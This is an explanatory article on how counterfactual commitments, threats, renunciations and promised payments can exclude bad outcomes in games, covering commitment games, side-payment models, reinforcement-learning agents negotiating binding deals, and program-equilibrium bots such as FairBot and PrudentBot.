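# Using counterfactual commitments to exclude bad outcomes in strategic interaction between agents

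## Games, policies and outcomes that are threatened but never played

A counterfactual commitment is a binding rule about what an agent would do in a situation that, if the rule works, never arises. For example, a state binds itself to retaliate against an invasion, and nobody invades. A borrower signs a mortgage that lets the bank take his house if he stops paying, and he keeps paying. The invasion and the default affect what people do even though neither happens. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs, and the outcomes they hope to prevent include war, mutual sabotage and negotiations that collapse even though a deal was possible. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose.

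### Actions, policies and the path of play

An action is a single move, while a policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face, including those that never arise. Game theorists usually call a policy a strategy, a word with a looser meaning in ordinary speech.

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) illustrates the difference with a firm that is considering entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the newcomer stays out, its payoff (a number representing how much it wants the outcome) is 1 and the incumbent's is 5. If it enters, the incumbent can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Suppose the incumbent's policy is to fight any newcomer, and the newcomer therefore stays out. The incumbent's policy has then determined the outcome, even though the incumbent never took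 an action.

A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and the joint policy space is the set of all joint policies. Each joint policy produces one actual course of events, called the path of play. On the path here, the newcomer stays out and the game ends. The price war lies on a counterfactual branch, a possible course of the game that actual play does not reach but that affects what the agents choose. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading part of a player's policy as the other player's belief about what would happen on such a branch, which helps explain why the branch matters.

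### Which threats to believe

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual argument for taking these equilibria seriously, which is that if everybody believed some other prediction, at least one player would have a reason to prove it wrong. The entry game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the newcomer enters and the incumbent cooperates. In the other, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent would fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by this policy because it never has to fight.

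The second equilibrium depends on a threat that is not credible. A threat is credible if the agent would want to carry it out when the time came, but once the newcomer is in the market, the incumbent gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting. Game theorists therefore often require more than a Nash equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is the best available from every point of the game onwards, whether or not play reaches that point. In a short game, one can find it by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then the choice before it, and so on back to the start. Here the incumbent would cooperate, so the newcomer enters and there is no price war.

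Whether to rule out the equilibrium in which the incumbent's threat to fight keeps the newcomer out depends on whether the incumbent can change its mind, which the payoffs don't specify. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, notes that the simplest model of a game, in which everyone picks a policy once and for all, already treats the players as committed. Backward induction suits players who can reconsider at every step. A commitment moves an agent from the second situation to the first. Here, a commitment means a fact, verifiable by others, that an agent's policy lies in a stated subset of those it could adopt. If the incumbent has verifiably ruled out every policy except fighting, its threat is credible and the newcomer does well to stay out.

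Backward induction is also an unreliable guide to what people do. In the centipede game, two players take turns either stopping or continuing, and continuing costs the mover one dollar but gives the other player two dollars. Backward induction predicts that the first player stops at once. Osborne and Rubinstein report that people in experiments tend to continue for a while, partly because they are unsure how the other person reasons. Subgame perfection may therefore not correctly predict which threats will deter people.

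### The destruction game and Chicken

Two small games serve as test cases from here on. The players are Row and Column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first. In the destruction game, each player chooses Cooperate, Defect or Destroy.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row destroys** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

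Without the Destroy option, this game is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of self-interest leaving everyone worse off. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. So both defect and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who head straight for each other.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
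|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each player gets 0 instead of 2 when both are aggressive. A driver therefore does better to swerve if the other goes straight. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third, each driver independently goes straight or swerves with equal probability. Both actions then have an average payoff of 2, and the cars collide one time in four.

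An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. In Chicken it is 1, since a driver who swerves never gets less. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 2, which a player can guarantee by defecting. The option to play Destroy lowers it to 0 for both players, because neither can protect itself from the other's bomb.

The baseline is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement, and any agreement must improve on it for everyone. If talks in the destruction game break down and both sides simply look after themselves, they defect, and the baseline is 2 each even though the security levels are 0. If a breakdown means that somebody destroys, the baseline is 0. Column's payoff of 1 in the outcome (4, 1) is therefore a loss against the first baseline and a gain against the second. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas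 Schelling (1980) describes a kind of threat that changes only the baseline, without demanding any particular outcome.

### The puzzle of the unused bomb

A player never gains by playing Destroy, because it is the worst reply if the other player cooperates or defects, and if the other player destroys, every reply gives them the same payoff. Both players destroying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though it is hard to see why anyone would aim for it. Removing Destroy from the game leaves the prisoner's dilemma.

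Now suppose Column moves first and Row sees the move before replying. Row still has three actions, but it has 27 policies, because it must choose one of three replies to each of Column's three moves. If Row cannot commit to a policy, backward induction leads to mutual defection. Row would defect whether Column cooperated or defected, so Column defects, and both get 2.

Suppose instead that Row commits to the policy "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy". Column gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it does anything else, so it cooperates while Row defects, and the payoffs are (4, 1). Neither player uses Destroy, yet Column gets less than the 2 it could have guaranteed itself if Destroy were unavailable. The threat depends on Destroy because the worst Row could otherwise do to a defecting Column is defect too, which would leave Column with 2, more than it gets by cooperating.

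This joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which Column moves first, since Row cannot do better than 4 and Column prefers 1 to 0. As in the price war, it is not subgame perfect, because Row would lose 2 by destroying if Column did defect. The threat works only if Row can bind itself and Column can see that it has. When the players move simultaneously, Row also needs a way to make its action depend on Column's. Schelling's solution is to demand an enforceable promise from the other side in advance. Another is to use programs that read each other's code before they act.

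### Schelling on threats and promises

Schelling calls a declaration a "threat" only if the speaker would rather not carry it out when the time comes. He prefers to call it a "warning" if the speaker would do the same thing anyway. In the destruction game, "if you defect, I will defect" is a warning, and "if you defect, I will destroy" is a threat.

He also distinguishes a threat from an ordinary commitment, which fixes what one does regardless of the other side. An ordinary commitment is enough in Chicken. A commenter on a forum review of the book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, gives the classic way to make one, ripping out one's steering wheel. If the other driver has seen this happen, he swerves, and the payoffs are (4, 1). In the destruction game, an ordinary commitment doesn't help Row, which gets 2 if it commits to defecting and 0 if it commits to destroying. Row can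 get 4 only with a conditional commitment, which makes its action depend on Column's.

Schelling treats a commitment as a penalty that an agent attaches to every course of action except one. After Column has defected, Row gets 2 by defecting and 0 by destroying, so the penalty for not destroying has to be greater than 2. With a smaller penalty, Row would still do better by defecting, and Column can work that out. The destruction does not need to hurt Column more than it hurts Row. Compared with mutual defection, it lowers each agent's payoff by 2, and the threat still works. Schelling argues against the view that a plausible threat must hurt its target more than its maker, and he points out that threats of a price war or a lawsuit would make little sense if it were true.

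A promise also binds an agent to do what it would otherwise prefer not to do, but in the other side's favour. Row might promise to cooperate if Column cooperates, and otherwise defect. Column then gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both get 3 without involving the bomb. But Row now has to keep its word and give up the 4 it could have had by defecting at the last moment. A promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, whereas "a successful threat is one that is not carried out," as Schelling puts it. In this game, Row loses 1 by keeping its promise if Column complies. With the threat, Row loses nothing if Column complies and 2 if Column defects anyway.

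An agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds, but the forum post *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out a drawback. Keeping four promises gives others some reason to trust the fifth, whereas making four successful threats gives them no evidence that the agent would carry out the fifth. To earn a reputation for carrying out threats, an agent must let some of them fail or visibly invest in the means to fulfil them.

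Threats sometimes fail, because Column may not notice the commitment or Row may have misjudged what Column wants. Schelling's remedy is to make a smaller threat, and his reasoning also applies to the destruction game. Let P be the chance that Column defects despite the threat, for reasons unrelated to the threat's size. A threat of certain destruction is worth 4(1 − P) to Row, which beats the ordinary 2 only if P is below one half. Suppose Row instead threatens to destroy with probability π and otherwise to defect. Column then expects 2(1 − π) from defecting, which is less than the 1 it gets from cooperating if π exceeds one half. If Row sets π just above one half, it still gets about 1 on average when the threat fails. The threat is then worth roughly 4(1 − P) + P, or 4 − 3P, which beats 2 as long as P is below two thirds. Schelling concedes that treating P as independent of π is a special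 assumption. If some opponents are merely harder to deter than others, a smaller threat will fail more often.

Threats often have to be paired with promises. Schelling imagines a robber with six bullets in his gun holding up twenty men. They can beat him without loss if they visibly commit to rushing him and also commit to sparing his life once they have caught him. Without the promise, he has nothing to gain by surrendering. Row's threat in the destruction game also includes a promise, not to destroy if Column cooperates, but Row would keep it anyway because Row gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator.

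### Four ways to exclude an outcome

Threatening is one of four ways commitments can keep an outcome from happening. Unlike the other three, it works only if the bad outcome remains possible, which leads to some well-known paradoxes about deterrence.

Agents can also give up options. If Row and Column both dismantle their means of destruction, and each can see that the other has done so, the security levels return to 2 and the threat behind (4, 1) is gone. Both have to do it, since Row's bomb endangers only Column. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to make the island useless to do so.

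Promised payments work by changing what a tempting action is worth. Suppose payoffs are in money and each player signs a contract to pay the other 2 if it defects while the other cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, so cooperating, which earns 3, is better. If both cooperate, neither owes anything. Schelling counts the "right to be sued" among the useful privileges of a corporation for the same reason, because a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow.

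The remaining way is to replace the conflict with something less harmful. A scaled-down threat comes close, but it only makes the destruction less likely without replacing it. Chicken is a clearer example. Two drivers who each toss their own coin get 2 on average and sometimes crash. If they toss one shared coin and agree that the loser swerves, each gets 2.5 on average and they never crash. The loser may well resent the result, but he has no reason to defy it, because he gets 0 if both drivers go straight.

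## Giving up options and promising payments that never fall due

An agent can often exclude an outcome without threatening anyone, either by giving up some of its own options or by promising to pay money in situations it expects won't arise. Both methods require a more exact definition of commitment.

### What counts as a commitment

Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could adopt. A commitment verifiably restricts the agent to a nonempty subset Φ of Π. Most commitments fall between ruling out nothing (Φ = Π) and leaving the agent only one policy.

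In the version of the destruction game where Column moves first, Row has 27 policies. If Row gives up Destroy, it keeps 8 of them, since it has two possible replies to each of Column's three moves. If Row binds itself to destroy whenever Column defects, it keeps 9, which are enough to support the threat that earned it a payoff of 4. Renunciations and threats therefore fit the same definition and differ only in which policies the agent discards.

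Like a commitment, a plan picks out a policy, but the agent can drop a plan whenever it likes. A prediction can be perfectly reliable even if nothing binds the agent. For example, Column can predict that Row will defect in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives Row a higher payoff, even though Row hasn't ruled out cooperating. A spoken promise becomes a commitment only when something rules out breaking it, such as a court, a deposit or a program that the other side can read, and the other side can tell that breaking it is ruled out.

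### Ruling out actions before the game

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies two-stage games in which the players first simultaneously commit to subsets of their strategies, then play the game that remains. The restrictions are unconditional, so what Row gives up cannot depend on what Column gives up.

Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a small example in which this helps both players.

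| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better with B whatever Column does, and Column wants to match Row. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to play B, which gives each 1. If Row gives up B beforehand, Column plays A and both get 2. Row loses nothing by giving up the 3 in the bottom left cell, because Column would never play A against someone who was free to play B.

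The commitment stage adds possible outcomes without removing the old ones. As Ishii explains, both players can give up every option except B, and then neither would have gained by keeping more options. The same is true of any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Players who expect a bad equilibrium can therefore still end up in it.

Column also has to see clearly what Row has given up. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 1995) shows that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Ishii's example can show why. Suppose Column learns of Row's restriction from a slightly unreliable report. If Column is already sure that Row has given up B, it will dismiss any contrary report as an error and play A. Row then does better by keeping B and collecting 3, so Column had no good reason to be sure. This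 argument assumes that neither player randomises, but it explains why the definition of commitment includes verification.

Unconditional restrictions do not lead to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet only once. If Row gives up Defect, Column defects anyway and Row gets 1. Renou shows that when the game is repeated a fixed number of times, commitment can lead to an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. This is possible because a policy for the repeated game already specifies how to respond to the other player's earlier moves.

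In a three-round game with the payoffs used so far, suppose Row commits to tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying Column's previous move. Column's best response is to cooperate twice and defect in the last round. Column then gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 and Row gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, whereas without commitment both would defect throughout and get 6 each. This outcome is efficient, but Row gets more by committing to defect in the first round and copy Column from then on. Both then get 8, which is less than the 9 each would get if both cooperated in all three rounds.

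### Caps, floors and tax rates

Many real restrictions concern quantities, such as a firm's capacity or a ceiling on a tax. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) analyse two players who each choose a number from an interval. Each player's payoff has a single peak in its own choice. Before playing, each can shrink its interval from one end or both. One application is tax competition, in which countries undercut one another to attract capital.

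In an invented example, two countries each set a tax rate between 0 and 50 per cent. Each country's best rate is 10 plus half the other country's rate. Its welfare is the other country's rate minus 1/45 of the squared distance between its own rate and its best rate. Without commitments, both countries choose 20 and each has a welfare of 20.

Suppose one country binds itself to a rate of 40. The other's best reply is 30. The committed country then has a welfare of 30 − 225/45 = 25 and the other has 40, so both gain, though each would prefer the other to commit first.

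The country that replies can also use a restriction. If it rules out any rate above 25, the other country has no reason to go beyond 30, because a higher rate would no longer draw a higher reply. Bade and colleagues prove that every outcome the players can reach by restricting themselves can also be reached by having one player fix a single action and the other give up every action on one side of its best reply to it.

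The proof depends on showing that at least one player must be choosing its best reply. Suppose neither were. Each player's action would then be at the edge of the options it had kept. One player could commit instead to an action slightly nearer to its best reply, and the other would stay at the edge of its own options. The first player would gain, so the original pair of commitments was not an equilibrium.

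The same fact explains why, as Bade and colleagues show, these commitments almost never lead to an efficient outcome. If the rates in the example moved from 40 and 30 to 41 and 33, both countries would gain, with welfare of about 28.3 for the country that committed and about 40.9 for the other. But the country with the lower rate would rather cut it to 30.5, and an unconditional commitment by the other would not prevent that. The published version, by Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), stresses the more hopeful finding that in some games the players can reach outcomes better for both than any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

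Bade and colleagues also prove that in their single-peaked games, letting the players restrict themselves step by step doesn't change which outcomes they can reach. This isn't true in general for games with a short list of actions. Ishii constructs a game with five actions each, in which the only Nash equilibrium gives both players 1. With one round of restrictions and no randomising, they can reach at most 2 each, but with four rounds they can reach 9 and 10. Row first gives up the action it would have used to exploit Column's restraint. Column can then safely give something up, and the players continue taking turns. In another of Ishii's examples, one round of restrictions has no equilibrium unless the players randomise over what to give up.

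### Giving up the bomb alone

Suppose Row gives up Destroy in the destruction game and Column does not. Column now gets at least 2 by defecting and 0 by destroying, which rules out the equilibrium in which both destroy and leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

But if Column can make its action depend on Row's, it can still use the threat that earlier got Row a payoff of 4, this time to get 4 for itself and leave Row with 1. Disarming has raised Column's security level from 0 to 2 but left Row's at 0, and Row can no longer make the same threat.

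Each side therefore has good reason to give up options only if the other does too. Row cannot protect itself by giving up more on its own, because if it also gives up Defect, Column no longer needs a threat to get 4.

### Payments from an outsider

Promised payments leave every action available but change what some actions are worth to the players. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who wants to influence a game but cannot change its rules, forbid any action or fine anybody. The outsider can only promise to pay certain players specific sums if particular combinations of actions occur, and the players believe these promises.

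The outsider also wants to assume very little about how the players reason. It assumes only that they avoid dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. To implement a joint policy z, the outsider must therefore promise enough to make each player's part in z dominate all that player's alternatives. The cost is what the outsider pays when everybody does their part, and the lowest possible cost is

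k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, xᵢ is any action available to player i, zᵢ is player i's action in z, and z₋ᵢ is the other players' actions in z. The formula adds up the most that each player could gain by departing from z while the others keep to it.

The outsider can promise player i a large sum for playing zᵢ if the others depart from z. This promise costs nothing, because the others will not depart from z. If the others keep to z, player i must not gain by deviating, so the outsider has to actually pay player i the most that i could gain by doing so. Making zᵢ strictly better in some case need not cost anything extra, since the outsider can promise that bonus for an outcome that won't occur.

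Every term in the sum is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, since that is when nobody gains by deviating. Among joint policies in which nobody randomises, a credible outsider can therefore implement the Nash equilibria, and only those, without paying anything. If one of these equilibria avoids a bad outcome, the outsider can exclude that outcome for free by implementing that equilibrium.

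The theorem requires payoffs in money and at least two actions for every player. Without a second action, there might be no unreached outcome for which the outsider could promise the bonus. The theorem covers games with finitely many actions and extends to infinite games with continuous payoffs and suitably bounded sets of actions. The outsider must know the payoffs and be able to observe the players' actions, and the players must believe that the outsider will pay.

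### A free solution to Chicken

Suppose the outsider wants Row to go straight and Column to swerve. It promises to pay 2 to Row if both go straight and 2 to Column if both swerve. The payoffs, including the promised money, are as follows.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row now does better by going straight whatever Column does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if Column swerves and 2 instead of 1 if Column goes straight. Column does better by swerving whatever Row does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if Row swerves and 1 instead of 0 if Row goes straight. So Row goes straight, Column swerves, and the outsider pays nothing, because both promises concern cells that the players never reach.

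The promise to Row makes going straight better for Row than swerving, even when Column also goes straight. Column knows this, so it can't frighten Row into swerving. The promise to Column removes its temptation to go straight when it thinks Row might swerve, because Column would now earn more by swerving.

The outcome is rather unfair to Column, who gets 1 while Row gets 4. If both swerved, each would get 3, but either would gain 1 by deviating, so implementing this outcome would cost the outsider 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz offer a cheaper way to get a fair outcome, which they call an implementation device. It lets the outsider coordinate the players' random choices and so implement for free any equilibrium in which they follow a shared random signal, including the one where a shared coin gives each driver 2.5 on average.

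### Ties, insurance and hidden payoffs

The definition of dominance allows ties, so in the destruction game defecting already dominates both cooperating and destroying. It is better against a cooperator or a defector and no worse against a destroyer. An outsider can therefore implement mutual defection, in the theorem's sense, without promising anything. But mutual destruction is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching to defecting while the other destroys. The outsider can remove this equilibrium by promising each player a small sum for defecting while the other destroys, which makes defecting strictly the best reply to every action.

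A larger promise also protects against the threat. Suppose the outsider will pay Row 2 if Row defects and Column destroys. Column's demand to "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy" now fails, because Row gets 2 by refusing and 1 by complying. Carrying out the threat would leave Column with 0 instead of the 2 it gets from mutual defection, so Column has no reason to make it, and the outsider never has to pay. But the promise puts the outsider at risk, because Column could demand money from it for not destroying.

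The outsider still has to pay 2 in total every time to get mutual cooperation, because each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. The contract described earlier, in which a player who defects against a cooperator owes that player 2, achieved the same result without any payment because it imposed a penalty. The outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model cannot impose penalties.

Hidden payoffs are a bigger obstacle, because an outsider who doesn't know which game the players are in may need to make contradictory promises. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, a player should choose the action Up in one possible game and Down in another. The payment promised for Up must exceed the payment promised for Down by at least 7 in the first game, but must be at least 1 smaller in the second. An outsider who sees only the actions has to make the same promises in both games, so no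 promises, however large, can meet both conditions.

An outsider who would accept any of several outcomes also faces a computational problem. Deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as games grow. The outsider can avoid this difficulty by implementing an acceptable equilibrium if there is one. Otherwise, it has to look for the cheapest combination of payments.

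### What if the payer cannot pay?

The outsider in Chicken pays nothing if everything goes to plan, but it may still need money, because its promises work only if the drivers think it likely enough to pay in the other cells. Suppose they think it would pay with probability q. If Column goes straight, Row expects 2q from going straight too and gets 1 from swerving. If Row swerves, Column expects 3 + 2q from swerving and gets 4 from going straight. The promises therefore work only if q is greater than one half. Below that, the drivers are back in ordinary Chicken, with both of its lopsided equilibria and the chance of a crash.

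Doubling the promises to 4 would lower the required probability to one quarter, but the drivers may find a larger promise harder to believe. A deposit is more reliable. The outsider has made two promises of 2 but needs to deposit only 2, because the drivers cannot both go straight and both swerve in the same game. It gets the deposit back when the game is over.

The promise has to be a commitment, with something that rules out breaking it, because an outsider who can pay may still prefer to keep the money. If the promise succeeds, the payment never falls due, so nobody learns whether the outsider would have paid, just as nobody learns whether a successful threat would have been carried out.

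### When the players make the offers

Often there is no rich and disinterested outsider, and the players have to make the offers themselves. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study what happens when players can make binding offers before a game to pay one another depending on the actions they take in it. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing.

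The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here is one of the easier cases. If each player offers the other the same penalty of 2 as in the earlier contract, both cooperate and nobody pays. Row can't gain by changing its offer while Column keeps its own. To get more than 3, Row would have to defect while Column cooperated, and Column would agree to that only if Row paid it at least 1, leaving Row with at most 3.

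But a player can also use offers for its own benefit. Suppose neither player has offered anything, and Row promises Column 1.1 for cooperating, whatever Row itself does. Column now does better by cooperating, while Row still does better by defecting, so this time Row has to pay. Row ends up with 2.9 and Column with 2.1. Both gain compared with mutual defection, but their total is 5 when it could have been 6.

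Mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium of the original game, is no longer an equilibrium outcome here, because someone always has a reason to make an offer. Bade and colleagues note that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains possible when players can only give up options, but some may disappear when players can offer payments. They attribute this difference to players' ability to undo each other's transfers by paying the money back, whereas nobody can restore an action that a player has given up.

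The order of the offers matters too. In a comparison with Jackson and Wilkie's model, *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who make offers in turn can reach a certain type of efficient outcome that simultaneous offers do not support.

Players are also more likely than a rich outsider to run out of money. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the penalty for doing so must exceed 1. If Row can pay only 0.5, it gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects even if the contract sets a higher penalty. Column can foresee this and will not rely on the contract. A deposit of slightly more than 1 from each player solves the problem, if both can afford it.

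### Experiments with people and learning agents

Theory tends to assume that agents who can commit will see how to profit from it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could make credible commitments before an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Responders exploited the chance to commit, but less than the theory predicted.

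Researchers can test whether artificial agents discover how to use commitment by trial and error. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical reward. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and then accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. If anyone refuses, they all choose freely, so no agent is bound unless the others are too.

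In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium under these rules, although mutual defection remains one. They designed their training method to help agents find the better equilibrium. When an agent updates its proposals, it considers how they will affect the others' willingness to accept. In one variant, the training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

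They compared their method with three kinds of alternative, averaging the results of each over ten runs. In the first, the agents learned independently and could not commit. In the second, a mediator trained to maximise the agents' total reward offered to act for them. In the third, from earlier work by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, the agents could agree on binding transfers of reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, for a total of −2. Without a deal, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so they had not become more cooperative in general. The independent learners and the agents with transfers both settled on mutual defection, for a total of −4. The mediator came second without constraints, but failed to settle on either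 outcome with them.

The failure of the transfers is weak evidence against promised payments. Zhu and colleagues say the transfers failed because the permitted contracts were not specifically chosen and there were no hand-crafted rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, a transfer of the right size makes cooperation the better choice, so a suitable contract existed but the baseline did not find it.

In a longer game, two agents started at opposite ends of a line. For each step an agent advanced towards the other's starting point, it gained 1 and the other lost 2. Over 16 time steps, only the agents trained with Zhu and colleagues' method learned to hold back.

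In another game, each agent got 0 if both chose the same action. If they chose differently, one got 2 and the other lost 1, so no deal about a single round could benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each of them a net 1 every two rounds.

The method also worked in larger groups. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the variant that penalises harmful proposals kept the agreement rate above 99 per cent with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. This is weaker evidence about self-interested agents, because the penalty trains an agent to avoid proposals that harm others. The simpler variant, without the penalty, also reached cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

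All of these games are small, and the environment enforced every deal perfectly. The experiments test whether agents learn to use a commitment device, but not how they might build one or what they would do if a partner could break its word. When a partner always proposed to defect, the agents learned to protect themselves by refusing the deal and defecting too. But they also learned to accept deals that favoured them, in which the partner cooperates and they defect.

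## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

The agents in those experiments could bind themselves on condition that the others did too, because the environment collected everyone's answers and enforced the result. Without such an environment, conditional commitments have a logical problem. If Row's action depends on Column's and Column's depends on Row's, the commitments may not determine what either will do.

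### Why "I will if you will" can be circular

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma both commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the commitments don't determine which will happen. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits both commitments.

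Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by making each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. In the shops' case, each advertisement must set a definite price for every advertisement the competitor could place. A promise to match the price printed in a competitor's advertisement meets this requirement. The promise to undercut by $50 does not, because it sets no price when the competitor makes the same promise.

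They also describe a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough lawyers. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, a spouse never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate. The commitments are not circular because each lawyer responds to the other's type, which is fixed before either of them acts.

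In a program game, computer programs take the place of the lawyers. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. There are three well-known ways to write a program that cooperates only with willing partners. It can compare the other program's text with its own, look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or run the other program to see what it does.

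### Comparing texts

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 2. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Comparing the texts doesn't require running either program, so the comparison always ends.

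The weakness of this method is that it treats any difference in the text as unwillingness to cooperate. If Column's programmer renames a variable or adds a blank line, both programs defect, even though each would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to judge every program on the list in advance.

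### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms apply to programs because a program's text can be coded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

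Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is less obvious because mutual defection also seems possible. Each might fail to find a proof that the other cooperates and therefore defect, which would explain why the other found no proof. Slepnev's argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove S itself.

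The argument for the two FairBots goes as follows.

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates. The same holds the other way round. Both facts follow from the programs' code.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. It would also give a proof about each of them separately.
3. By step 1, each program would then find the proof it was looking for, and both would cooperate.
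4. The axioms therefore prove that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove that both cooperate. Each program finds this proof, and both do cooperate.

Löb's theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing, but its proof is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and from this and L it can prove S. The system has already proved that S is true if S has a proof, so S is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if L has a proof, then S. That is what L states, so the system has proved L. Hence L has a proof, and S follows.

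The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a reversed FairBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will defect and otherwise cooperates. Two reversed FairBots defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". This happens even though the reversed version seems more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates when it finds no proof.

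Because a real program cannot search forever, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that gives up after searching all proofs up to a certain length. It defects against itself if the limit is too low to complete any proof, but cooperates if the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

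FairBot recognises a program that will cooperate with it, regardless of how that program is written, because the proof depends only on the conditions under which each program cooperates. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. The two programs can even use different axioms, provided that they share enough logic to carry out the proof.

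FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. Their improved program, PrudentBot, adds a second condition to FairBot's. Before cooperating, it must also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator.

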